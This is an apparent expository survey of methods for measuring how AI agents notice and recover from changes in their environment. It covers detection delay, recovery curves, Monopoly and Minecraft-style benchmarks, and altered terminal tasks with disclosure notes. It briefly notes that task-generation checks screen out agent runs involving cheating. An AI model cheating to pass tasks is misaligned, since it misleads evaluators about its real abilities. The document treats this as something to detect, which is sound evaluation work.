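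A failure is seven times as likely after the change as before it (0.7 / 0.1), so each failure multiplies the odds of a change by 7. One failure raises them to 7 to 49, or 1 to 7, so the tool is probably still fine. Two consecutive failures make the odds even, and three raise them to 7 to 1. A success is a third as likely after the change as before it (0.3 / 0.9), so it divides the odds by 3. A success after two failures would therefore lower them to 1 to 3.

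How long the agent should wait depends on how much harm a false alarm does. The table below gives the average number of calls before each policy raises an alarm, first when the tool still works at its old rate and then when it has changed.

| Alarm after | Odds of a change | Calls until a false alarm | Calls until a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 1 to 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 2 failures in a row | 1 to 1 | 110 | 3.5 |
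| 3 failures in a row | 7 to 1 | 1,110 | 6.4 |

Waiting for a third failure delays detection of a real change by about three calls but makes false alarms ten times rarer. One failure may be enough if an alarm only leads the agent to check another source, but waiting for three is sensible if an alarm makes the agent abandon a half-finished job and call in a human.

Some delay is therefore rational, and evaluators should compare an agent's delay with the delay an ideal observer would need at the same false-alarm rate. A real agent will usually need longer because it hasn't been told the two failure rates. In other cases, such as the uniform drop in the Lisbon hotel prices, an ideal observer would need almost no delay, since a single look after the change should be enough.

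### Changes that leave the old solution working

Gamage and colleagues point out a weakness in how NovPhy tests detection. To ensure that agents really adapted, they designed every changed level to need a different solution from the matching normal level. This makes detection trivial, because an agent can report a change whenever its usual solution stops working, without having noticed anything odd about the gravity or the wind. They propose separate trials in which the same solution works before and after the change. NovPhy doesn't include such trials because its main purpose is to measure adaptation.

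The requirements for the two kinds of test therefore conflict. A fair test of recovery needs a change that makes the old plan fail, but that failure can alert the agent, so a demanding test of noticing must leave the old plan working. The switch to pounds in the Lisbon task is a weak test of recovery but a good test of noticing, because no failed booking will alert the agent. An evaluator who wants to measure both abilities needs some episodes in which the Belém sells out, some in which only the currency changes, and some in which nothing changes.

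The results from the human players show that people can recover from a change without noticing it. Players were least likely to detect a stronger updraft in levels that called for a single direct hit. The updraft looked the same as before, and they only had to adjust their aim slightly. Those who did not report the change adapted as well as those who did.

A change that leaves the old plan working can also be too small to be worth reporting. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of a missile that flies 51 kilometres when the agent has learned that the maximum is 50. They call this a *nuisance novelty* because it probably makes no difference to the mission. An evaluator could score a report of it as a hit, because something changed, or as a false alarm, because the change was too minor to matter, and should decide which before the test. The currency switch is easier to score, because an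 agent that misses it gives the user the wrong total.

### Alarms from a world model

Work on world models measures detection delay in steps within a single episode. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) trained agents in simple grid worlds, Atari games and robot simulations. They then introduced changes while the agents were acting, such as making the cars invisible in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The agents ran 300 episodes in each altered environment without further learning.

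Their main detector uses DreamerV2, a world model that maintains an internal description of the current scene. The model can estimate this description from the agent's history and the current image together, from the history alone, from the image alone, or from neither. Let D be the distance of an estimate from the one that uses both, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The detector raises an alarm when

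D(history alone) + D(image alone) > D(neither)

In a familiar environment, the history predicts the scene well, so the first term is small. After a change, the history misleads the model and the first term grows. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold, which would require guessing how large a change to expect.

Zollicoffer and colleagues measure detection delay from the first step at which the agent could have observed the change, so an agent isn't penalised for failing to notice it earlier. They measure false positives separately, in the original environment. They also report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly score from after a change is higher than one from normal operation, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

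Their comparison with an older detector, RIQN, shows why delay should be read alongside the other two measures. RIQN feeds its prediction errors into a running total, known as CUSUM, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, the evaluators increased the damping, which resists motion. RIQN raised the alarm after 1.7 steps on average, and the DreamerV2 detector after 25. But RIQN's false-positive rate in that simulation was as high as 68 percent, and its AUC for the change was 0.52, against 0.77 for the DreamerV2 detector. Much of RIQN's speed probably came from raising alarms whether or not anything had changed. The DreamerV2 detector's false-positive rate was 1 percent or less across all the environments tested, and it caught the invisible cars almost immediately.

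Even a detector with few false positives can mistake something unfamiliar for a change in the environment. In one grid world, the agent had learned to walk from left to right through a door to a goal. Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal, so when the agent reached it, nothing happened and the agent wandered back. The detector then flagged the view back through the open door, which hadn't changed but which the agent had rarely had reason to look at in training. The detector's accuracy in this test was 49 percent, compared with 91 percent when the agent had trained from both sides of the door. Ordinary unchanged runs would not have exposed the problem, because in those the agent reaches its goal and never turns round. To catch this kind of false alarm, an evaluator would have to send the agent off its usual route in an unchanged environment.

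## Measuring whether an agent recovered

After the environment changes, an agent that keeps working may do badly for a while and then improve. A plot of the agent's success rate over time is a *recovery curve* with four features: the level before the change, the immediate drop, the speed of recovery and the final level.

Researchers have mostly drawn such curves for reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tests these agents in small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach a goal. Once it has learned which of two keys works, the evaluators swap which key works. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid world inspired by the video game Minecraft. Both benchmarks change the environment between episodes, then let the agent continue training in the changed environment.

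### From 0.80 to 0.30 and back to 0.65

Suppose an agent books one trip after another, keeps notes between them, and books 80 percent of trips correctly. Then the price tool switches permanently from dollars to pounds. The agent mistakes pounds for dollars and starts overspending on most trips. Averaged over many repeats of the whole series, its success rate is 30 percent on the first trip after the switch, then 40, 50 and 60 percent, and 65 percent on each of the next six trips. An agent that picks hotels at random succeeds on 10 percent of trips after the switch. The original agent took 12 steps per trip before the switch and takes 15 once it has adapted, because it now checks the currency.

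With E for the original environment and E′ for the altered one, the main measures come out as follows:

| Measure | Defined by | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Balloch and colleagues | Unadapted agent in E′ − random agent in E′ | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| One-shot adaptive performance | Balloch and colleagues | Success after one episode in E′ | 0.40 |
| Asymptotic adaptive performance | Balloch and colleagues | Final level in E′ − random agent in E′ | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
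| Novelty impact | Goel and colleagues | Level in E − level immediately after the change | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Post-adaptation efficiency | Goel and colleagues | Time per task in E − time per task after adapting | 12 − 15 = −3 steps |
| Area under the success curve | Gamage and colleagues | Average success over all tasks in E′ | 0.57 |

The area depends on both how quickly the agent recovers and its final level. If the agent had jumped to 0.65 after a single trip, its area would have been 0.615, even though its final level would have been the same.

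Resilience and novelty impact can give opposite impressions of the same agent. Suppose a weaker agent succeeded on 35 percent of trips before the switch and 30 percent just after it. Its resilience would also be 0.20, but its novelty impact would be only 0.05 because its success rate was already low. Evaluators should therefore always report performance before the change as well.

The trip-booking agent regains 0.35 of the 0.50 it lost, or 70 percent. Its *adaptation gap* is the remaining difference between its success in the two environments, 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15. The curve can't show whether the agent could have closed that gap. Booking in pounds may be harder, and the evaluator could check this by running the agent with pounds from the first trip.

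An average curve can also make sudden learning look gradual. The average could climb from 0.30 to 0.65 because the agent improves a little on every trip, or because it works out the currency all at once, but on a different trip in each series. The evaluator has to look at the individual series to tell which happened.

### Fast recovery and efficient recovery

Balloch and colleagues ran the door test with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The agent trained for 500,000 steps, or nearly 2,000 episodes, before they swapped the keys. Its resilience was 0.05, and its reward after one further episode was 0.22. It took about 300,000 more steps to settle at a reward of 0.8, below its earlier level. PPO has no special way to handle change, so Balloch and colleagues treat these figures as a baseline for better agents to improve on.

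Agents in NovelGym have to make a pogo stick, which takes 13 actions, such as breaking a block of platinum and trading with a merchant. Goel and colleagues compared a hybrid agent, which follows a plan and starts learning only when an action fails, with a pure learner that carried over its earlier training. Both always succeeded before the change.

| Change | Agent | Novelty impact | Steps needed to adapt | Final success | Extra steps per task |
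|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees can be cut only with an axe | Hybrid | 0.69 | 68,160 | 1.00 | 117 |
| | Learner | 1.00 | 114,240 | 0.97 | 63 |
| A fence surrounds the trees | Hybrid | 0.41 | 66,400 | 0.95 | 169 |
| | Learner | 1.00 | 701,760 | 0.92 | 91 |
| The crafting table is on fire | Hybrid | 1.00 | 252,000 | 0.95 | 143 |
| | Learner | 1.00 | 127,200 | 0.96 | 103 |

The last column shows post-adaptation efficiency with the sign reversed, as the paper's results appear to present it. After the fence went up, the hybrid agent recovered about ten times faster than the learner, but its new solution wasted almost twice as many steps. The fire results are an exception to Goel and colleagues' statement that hybrid agents adapted faster in every case.

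They also tried a helpful change, a chest holding every ingredient for the pogo stick. The hybrid agent had no failed action to react to, so it never adapted to the chest. The learner saved only about three steps per task. Both agents would look perfect on success rate alone because neither lost anything, so a missed opportunity like this shows up only in the time the agent takes.

All these agents had tens or hundreds of thousands of steps to adapt. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that real-world robots rarely get that much practice, and an agent booking a single trip gets far less.

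### One episode has no curve

Many tests of language-model agents change the environment once during an episode and then reset it. Because the agent makes no further attempts after the change, the evaluator can't measure how quickly its performance recovers or what level it finally reaches. The evaluator can record only whether the agent reached the goal, how many extra steps it took, and, if the goal became impossible, whether the agent correctly reported that.

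Suppose the agent completes the Lisbon task in six steps when nothing changes. When the Belém sells out, it searches again and books the Chiado, finishing in eight steps, so recovery took two extra steps. This count makes sense only for successful runs, since an agent that gives up at once takes very few steps. It should also be reported with the success rate, because an agent that recovers only in the easiest cases will seem quick.

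Repeating the episode gives the evaluator two success rates rather than a curve, because the agent begins each run with no memory of the others. If the agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs without the change and 55 of 100 with it, the adaptation gap is 0.25, plus or minus about 0.13. The evaluator would need many more runs to distinguish a gap of 0.25 from one of 0.20.

### Final state, partial credit and cost

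The simplest way to score an episode is to check its final state, such as which bookings exist. But a missing hotel booking could mean that the agent got stuck or that it rightly stopped because every affordable hotel was full, so the grader also has to read the agent's final report. The final state also may not show harm done along the way. If an agent books the Alfama, realises its mistake, cancels and books the Belém, it ends with the right hotel, but the user may have to pay a cancellation fee.

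Partial credit can reward an agent for stopping safely. In the simulated fighter-jet mission, Chadwick and colleagues give 1 point for destroying the target in time without losing an aircraft, 0.5 for aborting without losses and 0 for failure. An agent that safely aborts every mission averages 0.5, the same as one that succeeds in half its missions and loses its aircraft in the rest. More generally, if success earns 1 point and stopping earns *a*, an agent maximizes its score by stopping whenever its chance of success is below *a*. Half a point may be reasonable when the alternative is a lost jet, but it is too generous for a booking agent that gives up while the Chiado still has rooms. For booking tasks, it is better to give full credit for stopping when the goal is impossible and none when it is still achievable.

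Partial credit for completed stages has a different weakness, which is that it counts work done before the change. If the flight and the hotel are each worth half a point, an agent that books the flight before the change and then repeats the same search until it runs out of steps scores 0.5 without recovering. The evaluator should count only the stages that the agent completes after the change.

Besides success, a benchmark can measure extra steps, computing time, money and harm. Combining these with success in one score requires weighting them, and the weights can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent succeeds in 90 percent of runs with 15 extra steps on average, and another in 70 percent with 2. If a success earns 1 point and each extra step loses 0.01, the first agent leads by 0.75 to 0.68. If each extra step loses 0.02, the first agent trails by 0.60 to 0.66. Reporting success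 separately from the other measures avoids this problem. Failed runs can also use resources and cause harm. Chadwick and colleagues describe an agent that didn't recognise the missiles' longer range and kept sending aircraft that were shot down. They count these losses separately from the mission score, which is 0 for a failed run however many aircraft the agent loses.

### Monopoly with changed rules

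The Monopoly tests in SAIL-ON, DARPA's programme on unexpected change, were an early attempt to measure detection and recovery together. Kejriwal and Thomas built the simulator at the University of Southern California and drew on a library of 45 to 50 changes. Their 2025 paper, *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describes the design, which dates from around 2020. The agents couldn't go offline to retrain.

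A small change to Monopoly can matter a great deal or not at all. A player normally has to own both Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, before building on either. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, it becomes its own colour group, and its owner can build there without owning Park Place. If both turn lime green, they still form one group, so nothing important has changed.

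Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report their agent's results from one round of these tests. Each trial had 100 games and one lasting change, which took effect at the start of a game rather than partway through one. Before the change, the agent won 76.5 percent of games against three programmed opponents, where an equal share of wins would be 25 percent. The next best team's agent won 63.6 percent.

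| Type of change | Difficulty | Trials correctly detected | Games won after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class (new kinds of object or action) | Easy | 40.0% | 71.1% |
| | Medium | 46.7% | 64.9% |
| | Hard | 48.0% | 28.9% |
| Attribute (such as rents or mortgage rates) | Easy | 90.3% | 70.5% |
| | Medium | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| | Hard | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| Representation (such as the order of properties) | Easy | 52.0% | 75.0% |
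| | Medium | 32.0% | 78.1% |
| | Hard | 32.0% | 81.6% |

After medium attribute changes, the agent won 94.4 percent of games, far more than before, so a change can evidently make a task easier. The agent may have noticed and exploited an opening, or its usual strategy may simply have suited the new rules better.

The programme's measure of recovery, *novelty reaction performance* (NRP), doesn't settle the question. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues define it as

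NRP = (agent's win rate after the change) / (baseline agent's win rate before the change)

The baseline is a competent player that can't adapt. Other SAIL-ON papers use the name NRP for different formulas. Kejriwal and Thomas describe it as the percentage change in the agent's own win rate. *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) divides the agent's performance after the change by the sum of that performance and the baseline's performance before the change, so a score above 0.5 beats the baseline. Suppose an agent's win rate falls from 80 percent to 65 percent, and the baseline won 60 percent of its games before the change. The agent's NRP is 1.08 by the ratio (65/60), a loss of 19 percent by Kejriwal and Thomas's formula, and 0.52 by that of Pinto and colleagues. The first and third scores both put the agent ahead of the baseline, even though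 its own win rate fell by 15 percentage points.

The ratio is also higher for agents that were strong from the start. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) reports a later Monopoly evaluation with at least 600 trials and a baseline win rate of 65 percent. Across nine groups of trials, the agent's NRP ranged from 122 to 150 percent before the change and from 113 to 152 percent after it. The scores before the change all came from ordinary Monopoly and correspond to win rates between 79 and 98 percent, so similar differences after the change are weak evidence about adaptation. The paper provides better evidence in a separate experiment that switched off the agent's machinery for handling changes. Without it, the agent's win rate fell from 83.2 to 76.4 percent for new actions, from 81.9 to 68.5 percent for new relations between properties,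 and from 89.6 to 72.5 percent for new interactions between players.

Pinto and colleagues point out another flaw, which is that NRP depends on whether the change helps or hurts everyone. They propose comparing both agents after the change, near the end of the trial:

ANRP = (agent's late performance) / (agent's late performance + baseline's late performance)

In their tests on Angry Birds, one agent had an NRP of 0.12 but an ANRP of 0.74 after a change made the levels much harder, so it was coping far better than the baseline. Another agent had an NRP of 0.52 and an ANRP of 0.49 after a change made the levels easier. It beat the baseline's old scores only because the game had become easier. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIL-ON's final set of measures, which kept the NRP ratio but added comparisons of this kind for the first tenth of the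 changed tasks, the last tenth, and all of them together.

Evaluators can also measure a change's effect before testing other agents on it. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) had a baseline agent play three tournaments of 10,000 games under each new Monopoly rule and graded the rule by how much it changed the agent's win rate. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give no such figure for the medium attribute changes, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise to 94.4 percent was due to the agent.

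Their results do show that detecting a change and winning afterwards are different abilities. The correlation between the two is only about 0.17 across the nine rows of the table. Holder and colleagues likewise conclude from the programme as a whole that how well an agent reacts does not depend directly on how accurately it detects changes. Some agents coped because their way of playing didn't rely on whatever had changed.

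After hard representation changes, Gopalakrishnan's agent correctly detected only 32 percent of them but won 81.6 percent of games. Even if it won every game in the trials where it detected the change, it must have won about 73 percent in the others, assuming each trial had the same number of games after the change. The others may include trials that counted as failures to detect because the agent raised a false alarm first. One likely reason for the wins is that the agent tracked rents and other values supplied by the game and used them to judge each move, so it could adjust to a new board without reporting anything unusual.

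Hard class changes had the opposite effect. The agent detected 48 percent of them but won only 28.9 percent of games. Even if all its wins came in trials where it detected the change, it won at most 60 percent of the games in those trials, well below its original 76.5 percent. Winning was still possible, since the best competitor won 43.2 percent of games while detecting only 24 percent of the changes.

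## Separating failure to notice from failure to recover

An agent that fails after a change has gone wrong at one of five steps: encountering the change, noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, revising its strategy or finishing the task. The transcript often shows how far the agent got. In the table below, the Lisbon price tool has switched from dollars to pounds.

| Step | Sign that the agent failed at this step | In the Lisbon task |
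|---|---|---|
| Exposure | None of its actions touch the changed part | It never looks up another price |
| Noticing | It receives evidence of the change but carries on as normal | It adds the new prices to its dollar total without comment |
| Diagnosis | It remarks on the evidence but finds no cause, or the wrong one | It decides that the prices are in euros |
| Revision | It names the right cause but keeps its old method | It writes that the prices are in pounds, then adds them to dollars anyway |
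| Success | Its new method works, but the task remains unfinished | It converts the prices correctly, then runs out of steps before booking |

Some changes become visible only after the agent takes a particular action, so it may never encounter them. The Monopoly agent in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* missed some changed relations because it sometimes went a whole evaluation without making the move that would have revealed them. In Polycraft, a game based on Minecraft, Goel and Lymperopoulos's detector consistently caught other characters' new behaviour when it didn't depend on what the agent did, but had more trouble when the behaviour appeared only in interactions with the agent.

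The GPT-5.5 run that built a web application without launching it likewise never triggered the crash that would have revealed the change. An agent may also touch the changed part and see no effect, so Singh and colleagues record separately whether the agent touched that part and whether evidence of the change was visible.

Their transcripts also include clear failures at the later steps. In one task, the agent had to count the lines containing the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO in some log files. The altered version stored the logs in a text encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters, so ordinary searches found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that its zero counts were suspicious and repeated the searches, but it failed to diagnose the problem and concluded that the words weren't there. In another run, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini looked at the raw bytes, recognised the encoding and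 got the counts right.

A Kimi-2.6 run reached the revision stage but failed there. It had to restore a lost update to a biography using Git, a program that tracks versions of files. An altered setting made Git reuse an old decision and keep the earlier text. The agent read the file and saw that Git had kept the old biography, but it accepted Git's "resolved" status and saved the file anyway.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar separation inside models. In a simulated grid world, a model could act badly even when information relevant to the task was still available inside it. Changes in whether its explicit beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of the changes in its actions.

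### Telling the agent what changed

An agent may notice a change without mentioning it, and a transcript won't show that it noticed. The *disclosed condition* avoids this problem. The evaluator tells the agent what has changed, but not how to respond, and measures how much of the lost success returns. An agent that then succeeds was able to cope with the change and lacked only the information, while one that still fails has a problem with a step after noticing.

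Psychologists use the same contrast with children. In the Wisconsin test nobody announces the new rule, but in the Dimensional Change Card Sort the experimenter tells the child to switch rules, for example from sorting by colour to sorting by shape. In *Stuck in the moment*, Garcia and Dick (2013) gave preschoolers the second rule again after a week or a month, and 70 percent still sorted by the first, so their failure can't be explained by not having been told the rule.

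SAIL-ON used a weaker form of disclosure. In the image and video tests described in DARPA SAIL-ON's *Open World Novelty Detection (OND)*, evaluators either left a system to detect the change itself or told it at which image or video the change began, but not what the change was. *LUMINA* (2026) applies the same logic to other difficulties of long tasks. It gives agents help with planning, with tracking the current state, or with both, and measures what each kind of help adds.

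### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

Singh and colleagues built their disclosed condition on AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which automatically produces altered versions of existing tasks for terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a Linux computer. AGNI alters the environment before the agent's first step rather than partway through the task. The agent never sees the original environment and discovers the alteration while working, when something it took for granted turns out to be false.

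GPT-5.5 does nearly all of the construction. It attempts each task eight times, and the procedure keeps the tasks the model solves at least once. The model then reads its attempts alongside a reference solution and lists the assumptions the attempts relied on but the instructions don't guarantee. These cover what the agent can see, which tools it can use, what it has permission to do, and how the system responds to its commands.

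In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background, train a small model and register the model on the server. The successful runs relied on nohup, a standard command for keeping a program running. GPT-5.5 added a script that intercepts nohup and stops it from launching the server, although launching the server without nohup still works. GPT-5.5 also wrote a solution adapted to this change. The instructions and the test for success stayed the same.

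The altered task then has to pass several checks. The original reference solution must fail in the new environment, and the adapted one must succeed. GPT-5.5 makes eight fresh attempts and must succeed at least once. GPT-5.5 then reviews the transcripts, and the task fails this check if any successful attempt lacks a visible adaptation or any attempt involves cheating.

In two runs of the server task, GPT-5.4-mini got the error "Operation not permitted". In one, it read the launch log, identified nohup as the obstacle, launched the server without it and passed all the tests. In the other, it kept trying launch commands that used nohup and never got a server running.

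The evaluation uses 345 pairs of original and altered tasks, with 140 from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Singh and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a range of difficulties, so the average results reflect that mix rather than how often such changes happen in real software. GPT-5.5 rated how plausible each change was in practice and gave 72 percent of them a 4 or 5 out of 5.

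Giving one model so many roles creates some bias. The procedure discards any change that defeats GPT-5.5 in all eight attempts, which probably favors GPT-5.5 when Singh and colleagues compare it with other models. But it also targets assumptions from GPT-5.5's own successful runs, which could put GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, since other models could in principle avoid the changes by working differently. They rarely did. Across all models and task sets, agents touched the changed part in 90.7 to 99.0 percent of altered runs, so few of the failures happened because an agent never encountered the change.

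### Seven models in the altered environments

Each model attempted every task five times in each environment. Let P be the share of attempts that succeed, so that the adaptation gap is P(original) − P(altered). Singh and colleagues add two measures:

disclosure gain = P(altered and disclosed) − P(altered)

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 percent of original runs, 60 percent of altered runs, and 81 percent of altered runs in which it is told about the change. Its adaptation gap is 30 points, its disclosure gain is 21 points, and its recovery fraction is 70 percent.

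The table gives the adaptation gap in percentage points, followed in brackets by the success rates in the original and altered environments.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.5 (97.0 → 74.5) | 21.5 (93.2 → 71.7) | 9.1 (88.8 → 79.7) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6 (94.5 → 61.9) | 25.5 (65.0 → 39.5) | 29.3 (75.9 → 46.6) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.0 (92.7 → 74.7) | 25.3 (83.6 → 58.3) | 12.4 (73.8 → 61.4) |
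| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 (89.4 → 74.2) | 20.8 (70.2 → 49.3) | 12.0 (66.0 → 54.0) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 49.2 (78.6 → 29.4) | 35.1 (52.7 → 17.6) | 14.7 (28.0 → 13.3) |
| Grok-4.20 | 36.4 (71.9 → 35.5) | 31.7 (48.3 → 16.6) | 23.4 (40.0 → 16.6) |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 40.9 (64.5 → 23.6) | 22.1 (32.4 → 10.3) | 14.3 (21.1 → 6.9) |
| Average | 30.7 (84.1 → 53.4) | 26.0 (63.6 → 37.6) | 16.5 (56.2 → 39.8) |

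Every model did worse in the altered environments, and performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how much worse. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points in the original environment but trailed it by 12 in the altered one.

The gaps are hard to compare between models with different success rates on the original tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, the gap is 14.3 points for Mistral-Large-3 and 29.3 for GPT-5.4-mini. But Mistral-Large-3 solved only 21.1 percent of the original tasks, so its gap is 68 percent of its original success rate, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The average gap is smaller on Terminal-Bench 2 partly because models solved fewer of the original tasks there.

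On Endless Terminals, Singh and colleagues also varied how much three of the models reasoned before acting. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's success in the altered environment from 41.5 to 61.9 percent and cut the gap between its original and altered results from 44.0 to 32.6 points. For gpt-oss-120b, success in the altered environment rose from 22.2 to 35.3 percent, but the gap shrank only from 52.8 to 48.9 points because the model also improved on the original tasks, so most of its gain was not specific to adaptation. Kimi-2.6 did best in the altered environment at medium effort, with 74.7 percent, and fell to 70.8 percent at high effort.

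More reasoning may help an agent act on a problem without helping it notice one. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3). The reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 points less often, though they may have noticed some faults without mentioning them. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well.

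### What disclosure gives back

In the disclosed condition, Singh and colleagues added a note of two to six sentences to the instructions. The note identified the changed component and described its new behavior, without suggesting a workaround. Disclosure helped all seven models on Endless Terminals. The recovery fraction averaged 71.7 percent and ranged from 59.2 to 82.1 percent.

The note also supplies the diagnosis, so we can't conclude that failure to notice causes 71.7 percent of the adaptation gap. Suppose one agent never notices changes and another always notices them but never works out the cause. If both can cope once they know the cause, both will have a recovery fraction of 100 percent. The disclosed condition separates not knowing what changed from not being able to deal with it, but it can't separate failure to notice from failure to diagnose.

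The agent also gets the note before it has done anything, so it can plan around the fact that nohup won't launch the server and never has to abandon a failed approach. Singh and colleagues make this point and say that the disclosed condition doesn't measure adaptation. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, offers some indirect evidence that timing matters. Hints given at the start of a run worked better than similar hints given in the middle, apparently because the late ones came after the agent had wasted effort or settled on a poor strategy. However, those hints were about how to solve the task, not about a change in the environment.

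Extra information can also help with difficulties that the change didn't cause. In *AdaExploreBench*, agents normally lose sight of the cases they have already judged. Keeping those cases in view raised the average score of the models tested, which included GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 9.4 points, while removing the rule change raised it by only 6.2. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from helping agents learn the rules in the first place. Similarly, a note about a changed file could help an agent that would have struggled to find the file even if it hadn't changed. An evaluator could test for this by adding an equally detailed, accurate note about the same component to the original task.

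The gap that remains after disclosure is just as ambiguous. The agent may have ignored the note or failed to think of another method. The altered task may also be harder, since it can take extra work even for an agent that does everything right, and the harness stopped every run after 32 turns. Giving the agent the workaround along with the note would show how much of the remaining loss comes from failing to find one.

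### Equal recognition, unequal diagnosis

Singh and colleagues used their judge's labels to look for the point where agents fail when they get no note. On the altered Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong almost equally often, but their performance differed after that.

| Share of altered runs | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
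| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 therefore seems likely to benefit most from better checking, and Grok-4.20 from better diagnosis. Grok-4.20 failed in 64.5 percent of runs but missed the change in only 20 percent, so at least two-thirds of its failures came after it had recognised a problem. GPT-5.5 failed in 25.5 percent of runs and missed the change in 19.4 percent. It nearly always dealt with a problem once it had recognised one, so most of its failures were probably in runs where it never did.

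Their behaviour after an error is consistent with this. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed strategy, or a trivial variation on it, in 40.7 percent of runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in 9.8 percent. When GPT-5.5 diagnosed a cause, its next step was a successful revision 71 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for Grok-4.20.

Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.5 are hard to compare directly. Grok-4.20 also failed 28.1 percent of the original tasks, so some of its late failures would have happened even if the environment hadn't changed. Singh and colleagues also ran it in non-reasoning mode and GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, so they were comparing settings as well as models. But reasoning can't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without it and had the smallest gap on these tasks.

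The labels also come from a judge that is given the outcome of each run, which may favour the more successful model. The judge is based on GPT-5.5, so it may follow GPT-5.5's explanations more easily than Grok-4.20's. The 23-point difference in diagnosis is large enough that these biases probably don't account for all of it. Hand-labelling a sample from both models would check this directly.

### Recovering without noticing

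The five steps describe a typical recovery, but an agent can skip some of them. In another altered task, a stray character in the first line of a script kept the script from starting. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini identified that line as a possible problem but never found the character. It ran the script with a different command and passed all 15 tests.

Agents sometimes complete the task without diagnosing what changed. GPT-5.5 completed the task in 68 percent of runs where it revised its strategy without first diagnosing the cause, compared with 96 percent when it had made a diagnosis. For Mistral-Large-3 the figures were 16 and 57 percent. All seven models succeeded more often when they made a diagnosis, but the diagnosis may not explain the whole difference, since changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to fix.

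AGNI probably understates how often agents succeed by luck or robust habits, because its checks exclude any altered task that GPT-5.5 solved without visibly adapting. These successes are more common in tests without such a filter. The Monopoly agent in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) detected 73.8 percent of the changed versions of the game, and its win rate didn't always fall in the versions it missed.

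Noticing a fault may well help an agent recover, but Kraishan's experiment can't show by how much. Agents recovered in 55.6 percent of the runs in which they treated the faulty result as a problem and in 55.7 percent of the others, but this comparison mixes different types of fault. Agents were worst at noticing silently altered values, which often had no effect on the final state of the environment because the agent only read them. Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed. The ratio fell to 1.29 once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

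### Disclosing a change while the agent works

In a mid-episode test, the evaluator can tell the agent about the change at the moment it happens. The agent has the same half-finished plan whether or not it gets the message, so any benefit of the message can't be due to planning around the change from the start.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, use a design that would suit this. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and sometimes receives an outdated observation. They pause the run and continue it twice from exactly the same state, once with an intervention that fetches a current observation and once without. If only the continuation with the intervention succeeds, they call it a *rescue*. If only the other succeeds, they call it a *harm*. Over many runs,

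average effect = rescue rate − harm rate

An average gain of 10 points could mean that disclosure notes rescued 10 of every 100 runs and harmed none, or that they rescued 30 and harmed 20. Singh and colleagues report only averages, so their notes may also have caused some failures, for example by drawing the agent's attention away from the rest of the task.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the new observation alone couldn't explain the benefit of their intervention. An interruption might help simply by making the agent reconsider. A test that tells the agent about the change partway through therefore needs a comparison message that interrupts the agent in the same way but contains no useful information.

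By varying how much the message reveals, an evaluator could also separate noticing from diagnosis. Take a version of the Lisbon task in which the agent must also report the correct total (the figures are invented):

| Change | Message to the agent | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80% |
| Dollars to pounds | None | 40% |
| Dollars to pounds | An irrelevant notice | 42% |
| Dollars to pounds | "Something about the price tool has changed" | 52% |
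| Dollars to pounds | "The price tool now quotes pounds" | 70% |
| Dollars to pounds | The same, with instructions to convert every price | 75% |

The interruption itself accounts for 2 points. Alerting the agent adds 10, naming the cause adds another 18, and explaining what to do adds 5. This agent's main weakness is diagnosis, which a single disclosed condition would not have separated from noticing. The last 5 points may reflect the extra work of converting prices.

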